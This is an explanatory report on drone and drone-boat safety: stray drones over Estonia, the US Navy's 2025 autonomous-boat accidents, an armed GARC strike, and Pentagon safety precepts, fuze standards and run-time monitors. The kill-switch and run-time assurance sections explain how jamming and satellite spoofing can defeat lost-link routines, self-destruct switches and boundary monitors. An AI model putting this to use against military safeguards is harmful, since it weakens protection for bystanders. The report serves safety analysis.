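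The power station at Auvere is 2 kilometres from the border. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 48 seconds. The Straits Times' *Stray drones put Baltic states in crossfire of Ukraine conflict* quotes Estonia's military chief as saying that fighter jets were useless for defending such a place and could have responded only if the drones had flown deeper into the country. The commander of Latvia's forces said that in peacetime someone must see and identify a drone before anyone may fire. Latvian radar had detected the Krāslava drone about ten minutes before impact.

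Herem says Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. In August, people found the remains of a drone near Aakre, and the air force still does not know when it arrived. More radars and acoustic sensors should help with detection, but a detected drone may still be unsafe or difficult to shoot down. In ERR News' *Defense minister*, Herem says a pilot aiming down at a low-flying drone may have civilians in the line of fire behind it. Near the border, a missed shot could land in Russia. Sleet and the drone's weak heat signature make it harder to hit. According to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026), ground-based weapons near the border cannot fire in every direction either, because their munitions fall back to earth.

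Sometimes holding fire is the better choice. On 1 September, a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva. Estonia activated its ground-based air defences, and Turkish fighters took off. The drone turned back before reaching the border, according to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026). About 30 minutes later, another drone entered south-eastern Estonia and caused no damage.

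Constant readiness would also take more than 1,000 people serving all year, according to Herem's estimate in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Drones entered Estonia on about 1 day in 20 between late March and late November, so the crews would spend most of their time waiting. But the attacks can also bring several drones at once. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 11 November. A single fighter that could deal with one Reaper over empty mountains would be a poor response to four small drones in different countries.

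### Self-destruction under jamming

Hanno Pevkur, Herem's predecessor, wanted Ukraine to control its drones better. In ERR News' *Estonia expects Ukraine to improve drone control after airspace breaches* (2026), he described "kill switches" that could destroy a drone remotely or automatically if it left its course.

A remote switch needs a working link to a drone that may be 1,000 kilometres from its operators and surrounded by jammers. An automatic switch works only if the drone can detect that it has left its course. If the switch relies on the same satellite signals as the navigation system, spoofing can give both a false position, which is another common-cause failure. The drone may be flying towards Estonia while its computer shows it on the planned route, and the switch will not trigger.

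A timer does not depend on satellites, but it is too imprecise to protect a neighbour this close. A 1,000-kilometre flight at 200 kilometres an hour takes five hours. Allowing an extra 10% for headwinds gives the drone another 30 minutes, enough to fly 100 kilometres past its target. An independent navigation sensor would be a better check on position if its errors stayed small over such a long flight.

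The designer also has to assume that the enemy will try to trigger the safeguard. If a drone destroys itself whenever it loses satellite navigation, jamming becomes an easy way to destroy drones. If it keeps flying, it may stray into another country. With any lost-link routine, an enemy who can break the link can choose when the routine starts, and one who can falsify the aircraft's position may change where it ends.

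Ukraine and Estonia also have different reasons to accept false trips. If Ukraine sent 5,000 drones and an automatic switch wrongly destroyed 5% of them, Ukraine would lose 250 drones to keep at most a few dozen out of Estonia. The Estonian government would probably think this worthwhile, but Ukraine would bear nearly all of the losses.

Pevkur also asked Ukraine to plan routes as far from NATO territory as possible, according to WOKV's *Romanian jet shoots down what's believed to have been a Ukrainian drone*. The extra distance would help even if a drone's navigation and self-destruct both failed. However, any route to Ust-Luga must end near Estonia, and Ukraine has not been willing to spare the port.

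## The US Navy's drone boat tests of 2025

Unlike an aircraft, a boat with a fault can cut its engine and wait for help. Between May and July 2025, the US Navy had three incidents off California in which drone boats stopped unexpectedly or moved when they should have stayed still. Nobody was seriously hurt, and no account mentions explosives aboard.

The Pentagon was trying to acquire thousands of aerial and maritime drones by August 2025 under a $1 billion programme called Replicator. One of the boats it was testing was the GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), which is about 16 feet long and made by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. Other companies supply the software that lets such boats run without a person steering, including Anduril, which makes a program called Lattice, and L3Harris.

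The Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation of any of the incidents. The evidence consists of short official statements, company replies, video, an internal report that journalists saw, and what unnamed people told reporters.

### The boats that stopped in May

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice when boats rejected their inputs and automatically went to idle. This left them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel towed them to shore through the night, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes this account at length from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Shelby Holliday and colleagues. The exact number of boats that stopped is unclear, but The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises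 the same investigation, puts the number at over a dozen.

The safeguard was an idle state that cut the engine when a boat could not use its commands. This is a sensible default, because a fast boat without reliable instructions could hit something. According to the public account, the safeguard worked as designed but created a new hazard, as also happened with the unmanned boat that spun until its fuel ran out. It may also have tripped unnecessarily, if the commands were valid and the software misread them. The reason the boats rejected their inputs is not public.

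In a current of 1 knot, an idling boat drifts 10 nautical miles in 10 hours, and it cannot steer out of a ship's way. A better safe state might hold the boat in position, or let someone on a nearby vessel steer it through a control link that bypasses the autonomy software. But an extra link adds another way to send the boat the wrong command, which was the problem in the next incident.

Four sailors criticised the exercise in a routine follow-up report, which the Journal saw. They wrote of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril. They warned that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

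Both statements could be true. The towing crews apparently recovered the boats without a collision or an injury, and the sailors were warning about what could happen if the software was not changed. But the safe recovery does not resolve the sailors' complaint about the configuration or the company's advice.

Anduril answered the Journal and other critical reports in a blog post. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that a software fault had left several boats needing a tow, and that it was fixed before testing resumed. The company added that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such problems. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025) quotes the post as calling failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". Anduril also said the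 reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests, and suggested that competitors were behind the stories.

The reply confirms on the record that a software fault disabled several boats. Looking for faults in tests instead of in combat is reasonable, but the sailors were worried about the people near the boats during those tests. As Chomsky reports it, the reply does not address their charge that company representatives had misguided the military.

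### Many boats with one fault

A force of 30 boats should be able to lose one or two and carry on, but a fault in the software they all run can stop them all.

Suppose each of 30 boats has a 1 in 100 chance of going to idle during an exercise. If the failures are independent, no boat stops in about 74% of exercises, and two or more stop in only about 4%. If the whole 1% comes from a shared fault, no boat stops in 99% of exercises, and all 30 stop in the other 1%. The average is 0.3 stopped boats per exercise in both cases, so a reliability figure for a single boat would not show which case applies.

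Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the stoppages in May. Even if each of the 30 boats had an independent 1 in 10 chance of stopping, 13 or more would stop in only about 1 in 430,000 exercises.

Shared failures also overwhelm recovery crews. Suppose three towboats are available and each takes two hours to tow one boat to shore and return. Recovering a single stalled boat takes two hours, but recovering 15 takes ten, and the last ones drift for most of that time. An exercise planner who expects independent failures will provide too few towboats.

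One precaution is to launch a few boats first and wait before sending the rest. Another is to run different software on different boats, so that one fault cannot stop them all. The Navy's June test used GARCs with both Anduril's and L3Harris's software, although its purpose was to test the two products. The drawback of mixing software is that each boat has to operate alongside nearby boats that may behave differently.

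The number of boats at risk from a shared fault is also growing. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). An enemy who learned which inputs made the boats idle could try to stop many of them at once.

### The boat that moved under tow

On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor, north-west of Los Angeles. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said a preliminary investigation indicated that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and had accelerated past the support boat. Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention.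 NAVWAR would not confirm that the drone was a GARC, and did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

*Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, identifies the boat as a GARC running L3Harris's software. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. For the tow, the boat's engine was in neutral and its autonomy mode was off. A safety lock was supposed to keep that mode off until the boat was far enough out to sea, but a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock.

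A rule meant to prevent collisions helped cause the towboat to capsize. In autonomy mode, the GARC had to keep at least 80 metres away from all other objects, but a boat under tow in a harbour is almost certainly closer than that to the towboat. The GARC could not obey the rule without breaking the rope or dragging the towboat along. It sped away while still attached, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized.

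The captain had no way to take control of the drone. After he fell into the water, it turned back and came towards him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of another towboat placed his vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out. These crews happened to be nearby, and they were the only effective protection once the drone was out of control. All this took about three minutes.

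The three safeguards, neutral gear, disabled autonomy and the lock, were probably not independent, because software that can drive a boat must be able to take it out of neutral. Once the lock was gone, switching on autonomy could also put the boat in gear.

The public accounts still don't explain what switched the boat into autonomy mode. Disabling a lock allows the mode to change but doesn't change it, and Manson writes only that autonomy mode had "somehow turned on". NAVWAR's statement suggests that a single command started the engine. If so, the boat had no equivalent of the separate arm and fire commands that the Pentagon's engineers want for weapons.

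L3Harris said that the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company. The design may still have been inadequate, because people who send many commands will occasionally send the wrong one. When the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) selected the company to build a prototype, L3Harris (2024) described a system that could operate "hundreds – or even thousands" of unmanned craft simultaneously. If an operator could unlock a whole group with one message, a single mistaken message could release every boat in it.

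The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures. According to Manson, the boats also got a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Manson also reports that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. These are the clearest published safety changes from any of the three incidents.

The button is an independent safeguard if it physically disconnects the engine controls. If it only sends a signal to the autonomy software, a fault in that software could stop the button from working. Someone may also have to release the button by hand once the boat is at sea, which would be slow with 30 boats. The display lets a towboat captain check the mode before taking up the rope.

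Neither change lets the towboat captain stop a drone that is already moving. A tow hook that he could release under load would have freed his boat but left the drone loose in a harbour. Shutting the drone's fuel valve before the tow would avoid both problems, as long as nobody needed its engine on the way out.

### The collision in July

The third incident happened during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's leading drone boats. Videos obtained by Reuters show a drone boat hitting a stalled boat on its starboard side, vaulting over the deck and landing back in the water. Officials were trying to fix a software fault on the stalled boat when it was hit. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic.

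The videos make the evidence for this incident stronger than for the other two. Reuters verified them through two sources and by matching the landscape, the boat's shape and the marking GARC-096. The Maritime Executive judged by eye that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a GARC. It also noted that the GARC hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

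Either automatic collision avoidance or a stop command from an operator should have prevented the collision. It is not public whether the GARC's collision avoidance was on, whether its sensors detected the stalled boat, or whether anyone tried to stop it. At 22 knots, a boat covers 80 metres in about seven seconds, so an operator would have had little time to react, and the people in charge were already busy with the other boat's fault.

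The harm was limited mainly because no one was aboard either boat. A fully loaded GARC weighs 4,800 pounds, and at 22 knots it has about as much energy as a family car at 30 miles an hour. The harm could have been much worse if one had hit a small boat with a technician aboard. An impact sensor that cut the engine would at least keep a boat from driving on towards something else after a collision.

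As in May, a stopped boat had become an obstacle. Operators can order the other boats to avoid it, but this works only if the sensors and software can detect a small, motionless hull. They can also stop every boat, which leaves a field of drifting boats like the one in May. In a small test area with towboats standing by, stopping them all is usually safer, because drifting boats hit each other slowly. In a shipping lane or under attack, it could be the worse choice.

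### The paused contract

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from software failures and human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software, the person said. This resembles Anduril's remark about systems built on different assumptions, and it fits the June accident, in which a boat under tow tried to keep its distance from everything around it. Each company can test its own product thoroughly and still miss a fault that appears only when the two are connected.

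After the July collision, the DIU indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two unnamed people. The DIU and L3Harris declined to comment on the contract, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions about it. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the safety of its product.

The timing suggests that the accidents led to the pause, but neither side has confirmed this. The link to L3Harris is stronger for the June accident, when its software was running the boat. Reuters does not identify the software on either boat in July. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg had also questioned whether some of the Navy's drone boats were cost-effective, according to three people briefed on a meeting that month.

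### The same boats with a warhead

In mid-2025, Replicator's creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel, according to Manson. On 17 July 2026, during the multinational exercise RIMPAC, the Navy used a GARC to carry an explosive warhead into the decommissioned assault ship USS Peleliu. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the strike left a substantial hole at the waterline and that a second GARC filmed it.

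The Navy's video caption did not name the type of boat, but Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, who commands the unit involved, identified it as a GARC in a social media post quoted in Breaking Defense's *US flexes new ship sinking weapons at summer naval exercises* (2026). An anonymous source in TWZ's *Navy’s GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026) said the boat ran Lattice and carried a 1,000-pound payload. If so, the Navy used software from the same family that had stopped in May 2025 to run an armed boat.

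Corsairs had already gone into combat, in US Central Command's strikes on Iranian targets on 12 July 2026. The command said this was the first time US forces had attacked with drone boats. Both types of boat in the 2025 collision had therefore carried weapons within about a year of the collision.

Weinstein told the Wall Street Journal in June 2026 that the GARC was originally meant for a limited set of tasks but now also did escort and surveillance work (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Each new task can change what counts as a safe state. For example, an escort that goes to idle may lie in the path of the ship it is protecting.

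The successful strike is weak evidence that the engineers have solved the earlier problems, because a boat that failed on one attack in five would still succeed on its first attempt 80% of the time. The setting also limited the consequences of a failure, because a stray boat would have been much farther from bystanders than the one in Channel Islands Harbor. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Partner Nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026), the Peleliu sank more than 50 nautical miles off Kauai.

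A live warhead makes the idle state much more dangerous. In May 2025, crews could tow the stalled boats home, but few would want to tow a boat whose warhead might still be armed. If the warhead explodes on contact, an idling boat is in effect a drifting mine, though the one-hour Hague rule for such mines was not written with drone boats in mind.

Letting the battery run down works well as a backup on landmines, but it would take too long on a GARC. The boat carries enough fuel to run for about 32 hours at 22 knots, covering 700 nautical miles, and an idling engine uses much less. If the fuze draws its power from the boat, it could stay live for days. The warhead would need its own timer or a separate disarming command, and neither should depend on the autonomy software. TWZ and The Maritime Executive do not describe how the Navy armed the warhead or what would have happened if the boat had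 stopped on its way to the target.

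## The Pentagon's engineering guide for unmanned systems

The US Navy has not explained how it armed the warhead on its GARC drone boat, but American engineers have published general advice on designing such weapons. The fullest public source is probably the US Department of Defense's August 2021 guide to unmanned system safety, which covers armed and unarmed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels.

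The Pentagon ordered common safety guidance for all its robotics projects in about 2003, according to Demmick (2015), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*. Specialists from the armed services, NASA, industry and universities wrote the first edition of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, published in 2007. The department lists the 2021 edition among its system safety resources, and there is no sign of a later one. The 2021 edition therefore predates the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons and relies on the directive's 2012 edition.

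The guide consists mainly of 36 short rules called precepts. Nine are for programme managers, 12 for operators and 15 for designers. Five of the design safety precepts (DSPs) deal most directly with safeguards that fail.

| Precept | What designers should provide |
|---|---|
| DSP-7 | Safe start-up and safe changes between modes and states |
| DSP-8 | An abort function that puts the system in a safe state |
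| DSP-9 | Separation of safety-related software from other software |
| DSP-10 | As few serious risks as possible from a single fault or a shared cause |
| DSP-11 | A safe state, chosen in advance, for use after a safety-related failure |

The engineers meant the design precepts to "influence, but not dictate" particular solutions. A programme that departs from a precept should record its engineering reasons, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review them.

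### Choosing a safe state in advance

Under DSP-7, a machine that unexpectedly loses contact for a set time should go to a safe state, and the control unit should alert the operator immediately. The machine should also distinguish an unexpected loss from a planned one. For example, a drone that is due to fly behind a mountain for three minutes shouldn't head home after 15 seconds. But an enemy who knows about the planned gap can jam the drone during it without triggering the lost-link routine.

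A machine should also reject any command that is not valid in its current mode and tell the operator immediately. In June 2025, a message from the dock disabled the safety lock on a boat under tow. A towing mode that rejected such messages would have kept the lock on. But a month earlier, boats had rejected their inputs and gone to idle, which left them adrift, so a designer also has to decide what the machine does after it rejects a command. The guide gives "fail-safe" and "do nothing" as examples. Doing nothing is clearly better than any engine action when a boat is under tow, but a boat moving at 22 knots would stay on its old course, which may be worse than stopping.

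The guide suggests considering an expiry time for all safety-significant commands. This would deal with delayed orders like those that affected the SWORDS robots, as long as an order to stop never expired.

DSP-11 concerns the choice of safe state, which the engineers say should depend on several things, including the machine's location, its surroundings, who or what is controlling it, and any damage. Their example of a badly chosen state is the boat with the snapped steering cable, which spun until its fuel ran out. The remote shut-off switch they suggest would let an operator assess the situation before stopping the engine, which is useful because spinning in a small circle may be safer than drifting onto rocks. But the switch needs a working radio link. An onboard timer that stopped the engine after a few minutes would limit the danger even if the link had also failed.

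A machine also has to detect a failure before it can respond. The guide warns that kits for converting existing vehicles into unmanned ones may not detect faults in the vehicles themselves. For example, a driver can feel that the brakes have gone soft, but a kit that only presses the pedal may have no way to detect this.

Operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. If a field hospital has opened at the return point, this would help only if someone notices and changes the coordinates while the link still works. The engineers also want redundant preset responses to failure, such as more than one stored destination. A second destination is useful only if the aircraft has some reason to reject the first, and an aircraft that cannot detect people on the ground would still fly to the hospital.

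### Aborting one machine or many

Designers of an abort function first have to decide what it should stop. The guide mentions movement, firing sequences, machine learning and other autonomous behaviour, and calls for a defined list of the functions that the command covers. It also calls for testing the transition from each activity to the safe state. A command that safely stops a drone in level flight could be dangerous if sent while the drone is releasing a bomb.

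An operator may control many machines with one command, and the engineers consider the case in which one member of a group ignores it. That machine must be capable of an individual abort. Such a case could be common in a large group. Suppose an operator orders 20 drones to stop, and each has an independent 2% chance of missing the command. At least one drone will then carry on about one time in three:

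1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

To use the individual abort, the operator has to know which drone is still moving. The guide also proposes a unique identifier for each weapon or platform, and a display that shows the status of each one until the mission ends. With 20 drones on the screen, the operator may still need several seconds to find the right one, so a drone that does not confirm an abort should stand out on the display.

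The individual command may fail for the same reason as the group command, for example because the drone's receiver is broken. The guide says that an abort may need a separate command pathway to prevent this kind of common-cause failure. It also says the abort should bypass any artificial intelligence that could prevent the system from stopping, and describes this bypass as a "back door". An enemy could try to use it too, so the guide tells designers to consider how to keep unauthorised people from sending the command.

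One precept on human control prohibits an unmanned system from ever overriding a human request to regain control. Two others say that operators should be able to take control or abort a mission only where this is "appropriate and feasible". These precepts are compatible if the first covers what the machine may refuse and the others cover what the operator can physically do. A submerged vehicle may be out of radio contact for hours, so its operator cannot send an abort, but its software should still obey one that arrives. The design precept on aborts has no exception for cases where an abort is not feasible. The engineers also want systems to be able to abort automatically, so a submerged vehicle could comply by doing this when it detects a fault.

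### Keeping safeguards apart

DSP-9 calls for physical and functional separation between safety-related software and other software. The guide gives the example of a ground vehicle whose autonomous navigation software plans the route, while a separate program on another processor checks that the vehicle will not roll over. If the navigation program crashes or produces nonsense, the stability check keeps running. The separation also makes testing easier, because engineers can verify the small stability program without understanding everything the navigation program might do.

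Two programs on separate processors can still depend on the same hardware. If both use the same tilt sensor and it sticks at zero, the navigation program will plan a route across a steep slope and the stability check will approve it. If they share a power supply, one fault can stop both. Designers therefore have to trace the sensors, power and outputs of the two programs as well as their code.

The US Air Force has adopted a similar separation for aircraft. Executive Gov's *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* describes two sets of standards that keep mission software apart from safety-critical flight systems. One of them also allows autonomy software to move between aircraft, which should save development work but will also transfer any faults in the software. The Pentagon's engineers warn that a component proven safe in one application cannot be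 assumed safe in another, and advise paying special attention to interfaces. The Navy's drone boats illustrate the problem with interfaces, as their own systems reportedly communicated poorly with other companies' software.

DSP-10 covers single faults that can defeat one safeguard or several at once. For weapons, the guide calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch or firing by itself. Arming and firing require two different messages in the right order, and the guide extends this rule to safety-related commands in general.

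The guide also recommends storing safety-related data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use. If a fault corrupts one copy of a return point, the copies will no longer match. But if the crew typed in the wrong coordinates, both copies will be wrong and still match. To catch that mistake, the machine would need to check the value itself, for example by rejecting a return point that is outside the permitted area or too far to reach with its fuel.

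### Design before procedure

The guide supplements *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's 2012 general standard for system safety. Safety engineers use the standard to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each is, and reduce the risk until the responsible official accepts it. The standard ranks five ways of reducing risk from most to least effective. The table applies them to the tow accident of June 2025. The first two examples are hypothetical, and the other three are changes the Navy reportedly made or said it was making.

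| Order | Method | Example for a drone boat under tow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design that eliminates the hazard | Launch the boat from a ship at sea, so that nobody tows it out of harbour |
| 2 | Alter the design to reduce the risk | Fit a mechanical limit on engine power that stays in place until the tow is over |
| 3 | Add a safety feature or device | A physical button that blocks accidental commands |
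| 4 | Add a warning device | A prominent display of the boat's current mode |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Additional safety procedures |

All of the Navy's known changes are in the lower three rows. That may have been sensible for existing boats, since a button is cheaper and quicker to fit than a new launch system. But the boats could still lurch forward at full power if the button failed and nobody noticed the display.

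The ranking exists because design works even when people are tired, rushed or badly trained. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings. The guide similarly tells designers not to use operating procedures in place of safe design.

Procedures are still worth having. A rule at Lohatla could have kept the other crews out of the repaired gun's reach, but only if somebody had enforced it every time.

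The standard becomes binding when a contract requires it. If the contract does not name specific tasks, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which appears to be the current version, makes only two of its sections mandatory. Those sections contain the minimum requirements for an acceptable safety effort, so a contractor may have to give the Pentagon less detailed analysis than the standard's length suggests.

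The Pentagon has been considering whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard. By October 2024, a technical group had found 62 gaps in *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). If officials approved a revision, the Air Force would prepare the next edition in stages. The order of preference will probably survive in some form, since slides from a conference of the US defence industry association (NDIA, 2023) list one among ten elements that any replacement must have.

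### One failure in a million

The precepts set no general numerical limits on how often a safeguard may fail, but the engineers refer designers to MIL-STD-1316, which sets such limits for fuzes. A fuze keeps a munition safe until launch and later sets it off. The edition listed as current is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

Stephen Redington, a US Army fuze specialist, explains the requirements in a set of slides, *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington 2024). The table gives the maximum rates for launched munitions. These rates match those in the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*. "Safe separation" is the point at which the munition is far enough away that friendly forces no longer need protection from it.

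| Stage | Fuze arms too early | Fuze sets off the munition too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Redington says that fuzes in the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally. By the Second World War, designers had to make arming depend on two independent "environments", meaning physical conditions the munition experiences. For an artillery shell, these could be the violent acceleration in the barrel and the rapid spin that follows. Dropping a shell in a depot may jolt it hard, but will not also spin it thousands of times a minute.

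Using two environments reduces common-cause failure, because few accidents produce both. Two copies of an acceleration sensor would protect much less, since one hard knock could trigger both. If two features each fail 1 time in 1,000, they meet the one-in-a-million limit only if their failures are independent. With the 5% common-cause share used earlier, they would fail together about 1 time in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit.

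A small drone's launch is harder to recognise than a shell's because the drone takes off gently, and a gust or a careless handler might produce similar forces. Designers may have to use height, airspeed or distance from the launch point instead, but a false position signal could imitate some of these.

Engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is no higher than one in a million. Running that many trials is difficult, so they use fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could cause an accident. If two independent faults must both occur, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities and subtracts the chance that both occur.

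According to Redington, guidance from the Army's fuze safety review board sets the probability of failure for software and microprocessor logic at about 100% in these calculations. The engineer assumes that the software will give the wrong command and checks whether other features would still prevent an accident. For example, if the software can arm the fuze only after a mechanical lock opens, a design whose lock opens wrongly 1 time in 1,000,000 meets the limit. A design whose lock opens wrongly 1 time in 1,000 fails, even if the engineer claims that the software also errs only 1 time in 1,000.

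This assumption is pessimistic, but it avoids overestimating the protection that redundant software gives. Running the same program on two processors protects against a broken processor but not against an error in the program, because both copies contain the error and will fail under the same conditions. Having two teams write separate programs may help more, but both programs can still fail if the teams work from the same faulty specification. A mechanical lock is unlikely to share a fault with the software.

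Redington accepts that analysis will miss things. In one of his examples, a batch of certified components kept failing because someone had marked them with the word "pass". He concludes that safety depends on the quality of the assumptions behind the analysis, and that engineers should distrust calculations that rely on probabilities below 1 in a trillion.

The limits in the Pentagon's fuze standard also apply only up to safe separation. They are strict about premature detonation, which protects the people who store, carry and launch the weapon, but they set no maximum failure rate for an abort attempted ten minutes later above a village. A loitering munition could meet every limit in the table and still have an unreliable abort, so other rules have to cover that failure.

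One requirement in the same 1316E edition does apply later. The Department of Defense requires electrically fired fuzes to have a way to drain their firing energy within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of the fuze's arming life. Engineers must also protect the drain against common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way. This would be useful on a GARC that stalled with a live warhead, but towing crews would still have to know when the 30 minutes had begun, and a boat stopped by a navigation fault might still have a working fuze.

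### Run-time assurance

A fuze is simple enough that engineers can diagram every important path to an accident, but software that plans its own route or learns from data is not. The Pentagon's guide says that no finite amount of testing will necessarily reveal all the possible outcomes. Its chart of verification methods lists "TBD" (to be determined) for the most advanced kind of autonomy.

Run-time assurance is a way to use such software without having to prove that it always behaves well. A simple, tested monitor watches the complex controller and takes over when a limit is reached. The guide's main example is ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft. Its arrangement has three parts besides the complex controller:

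1. The monitor compares the aircraft's position, speed or other measurements with fixed limits.
2. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch stops the complex controller's commands from reaching the flight controls.
3. A recovery controller then performs a simple action, such as turning away, climbing or landing.

The recovery controller is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can therefore test it, the monitor and the switch much more thoroughly than the software these parts protect against.

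Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary, its controller would take it across on 1 flight in 100, and the monitor and recovery fail 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, the drone crosses on 1 flight in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 flights without a crossing. Testing the parts separately would take about 300 flights for the controller and 3,000 deliberate approaches to the boundary for the monitor and recovery. Separate tests are not enough if something that makes the controller fail also makes the monitor fail, because the two rates can then no longer be multiplied.

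The monitor also has to act early enough. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 40 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees needs about 163 metres to turn away. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 20 metres. Allowing 30 metres for errors in its position brings the total to 213 metres. A monitor that waits until the drone is 150 metres from the boundary will detect the danger correctly but still let the drone cross. One that acts at 500 metres will be safer, but will often interrupt flights that were about to turn anyway.

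The rest of the system cannot correct an error in the monitor. If spoofed satellite signals place the drone 1 kilometre farther from the boundary than it really is, the monitor will not intervene until the drone is almost 800 metres past the boundary. An error in the other direction makes the drone turn back too soon, perhaps into the path of another aircraft. A separate navigation sensor for the monitor would reduce both risks, but the designer then has to decide what the system should do when the two sensors disagree.

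A correct warning can also lead to a bad recovery. Turning away from a boundary is sensible if the airspace behind the drone is empty, but several drones that reach the same boundary together could turn into one another, even if each monitor works as intended. The recovery action is another preset safe state, so, like the boat's spin, it can be unsafe in some situations.

The guide uses the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a broader version of the idea. At a checkpoint, a person or tested software reviews the machine's plan and can reject it before the machine carries it out. The guide suggests limits on how long an autonomous function runs, where it runs, and how far it can affect the vehicle's movement. These are all fairly easy to measure.

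A simple monitor for the choice of target is much harder to write. A program can check whether a truck is inside a permitted area, but telling whether it carries soldiers or refugees needs much of the same complex software that the monitor is supposed to check. For learned models, the engineers also suggest rejecting any prediction outside set confidence limits and passing the decision to a person. This helps when the model is unsure, but a wrong prediction made with high confidence will pass the test, as would an error like that of the Patriot computer that showed a Tornado as a missile. If the link is down, there may also be no person available to decide. Run-time assurance is therefore more promising for keeping an armed drone inside its area than for stopping it from attacking the wrong people there.

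### Where the guidance is weak

All 36 precepts are recommendations that use the word "should", although the explanatory tables sometimes use "must", as with the individual abort. It is also hard to show that a manufacturer has failed to follow some of them. A manufacturer can always claim to have "minimized" common-cause failures, whereas a fuze that arms early 1 time in 100,000 before launch clearly exceeds its limit.

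Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, uses stronger wording. It says that a design "must not permit a single-point failure" with catastrophic or similarly severe consequences, and it requires safety-critical systems to be fail-safe. But DASA regulates aircraft, while the American guide covers everything from small ground robots to warships. Requiring two independent radios might be reasonable for a Reaper but absurd for a robot that a soldier carries in a backpack.

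Reviewers can also make advice a condition of approving an American weapon. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) explains that any munition a US armed service could use in joint operations requires a joint safety review. Fuze review boards need to know exactly how a fuze works, and the Pentagon has a separate senior review for certain autonomous weapons. A board could refuse a design with no independent abort, even though the precept only recommends one. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether boards do this, because programmes do not normally publish which precepts they disregarded or the reasons they gave.

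The phrase "appropriate and feasible" is a bigger problem, because the guide does not define it. An override may be infeasible because radio waves do not reach a submarine, or because the manufacturer left out a second receiver to save money. Only the first is a good reason to field a weapon without an override. The guide would be stronger if it required designers to identify when an override would be unavailable and provide another limit for that period, such as a timer or a boundary. This would be a modest change, because the guide already recommends such limits for autonomous functions that people cannot supervise.

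The least developed part of the guide covers what to do after an abort has failed. Michael Demmick of the Navy's ordnance safety agency, who worked on updating the guide, identified a similar gap in 2015, when he listed "fail safe autonomy" among six critical gaps in the 2007 edition. One of his examples was an autonomous system whose first response does not solve the problem. He cited the mid-air collision at Überlingen in Germany, where two aircraft descended to avoid each other. Each descent would probably have been reasonable if the other aircraft had stayed level.

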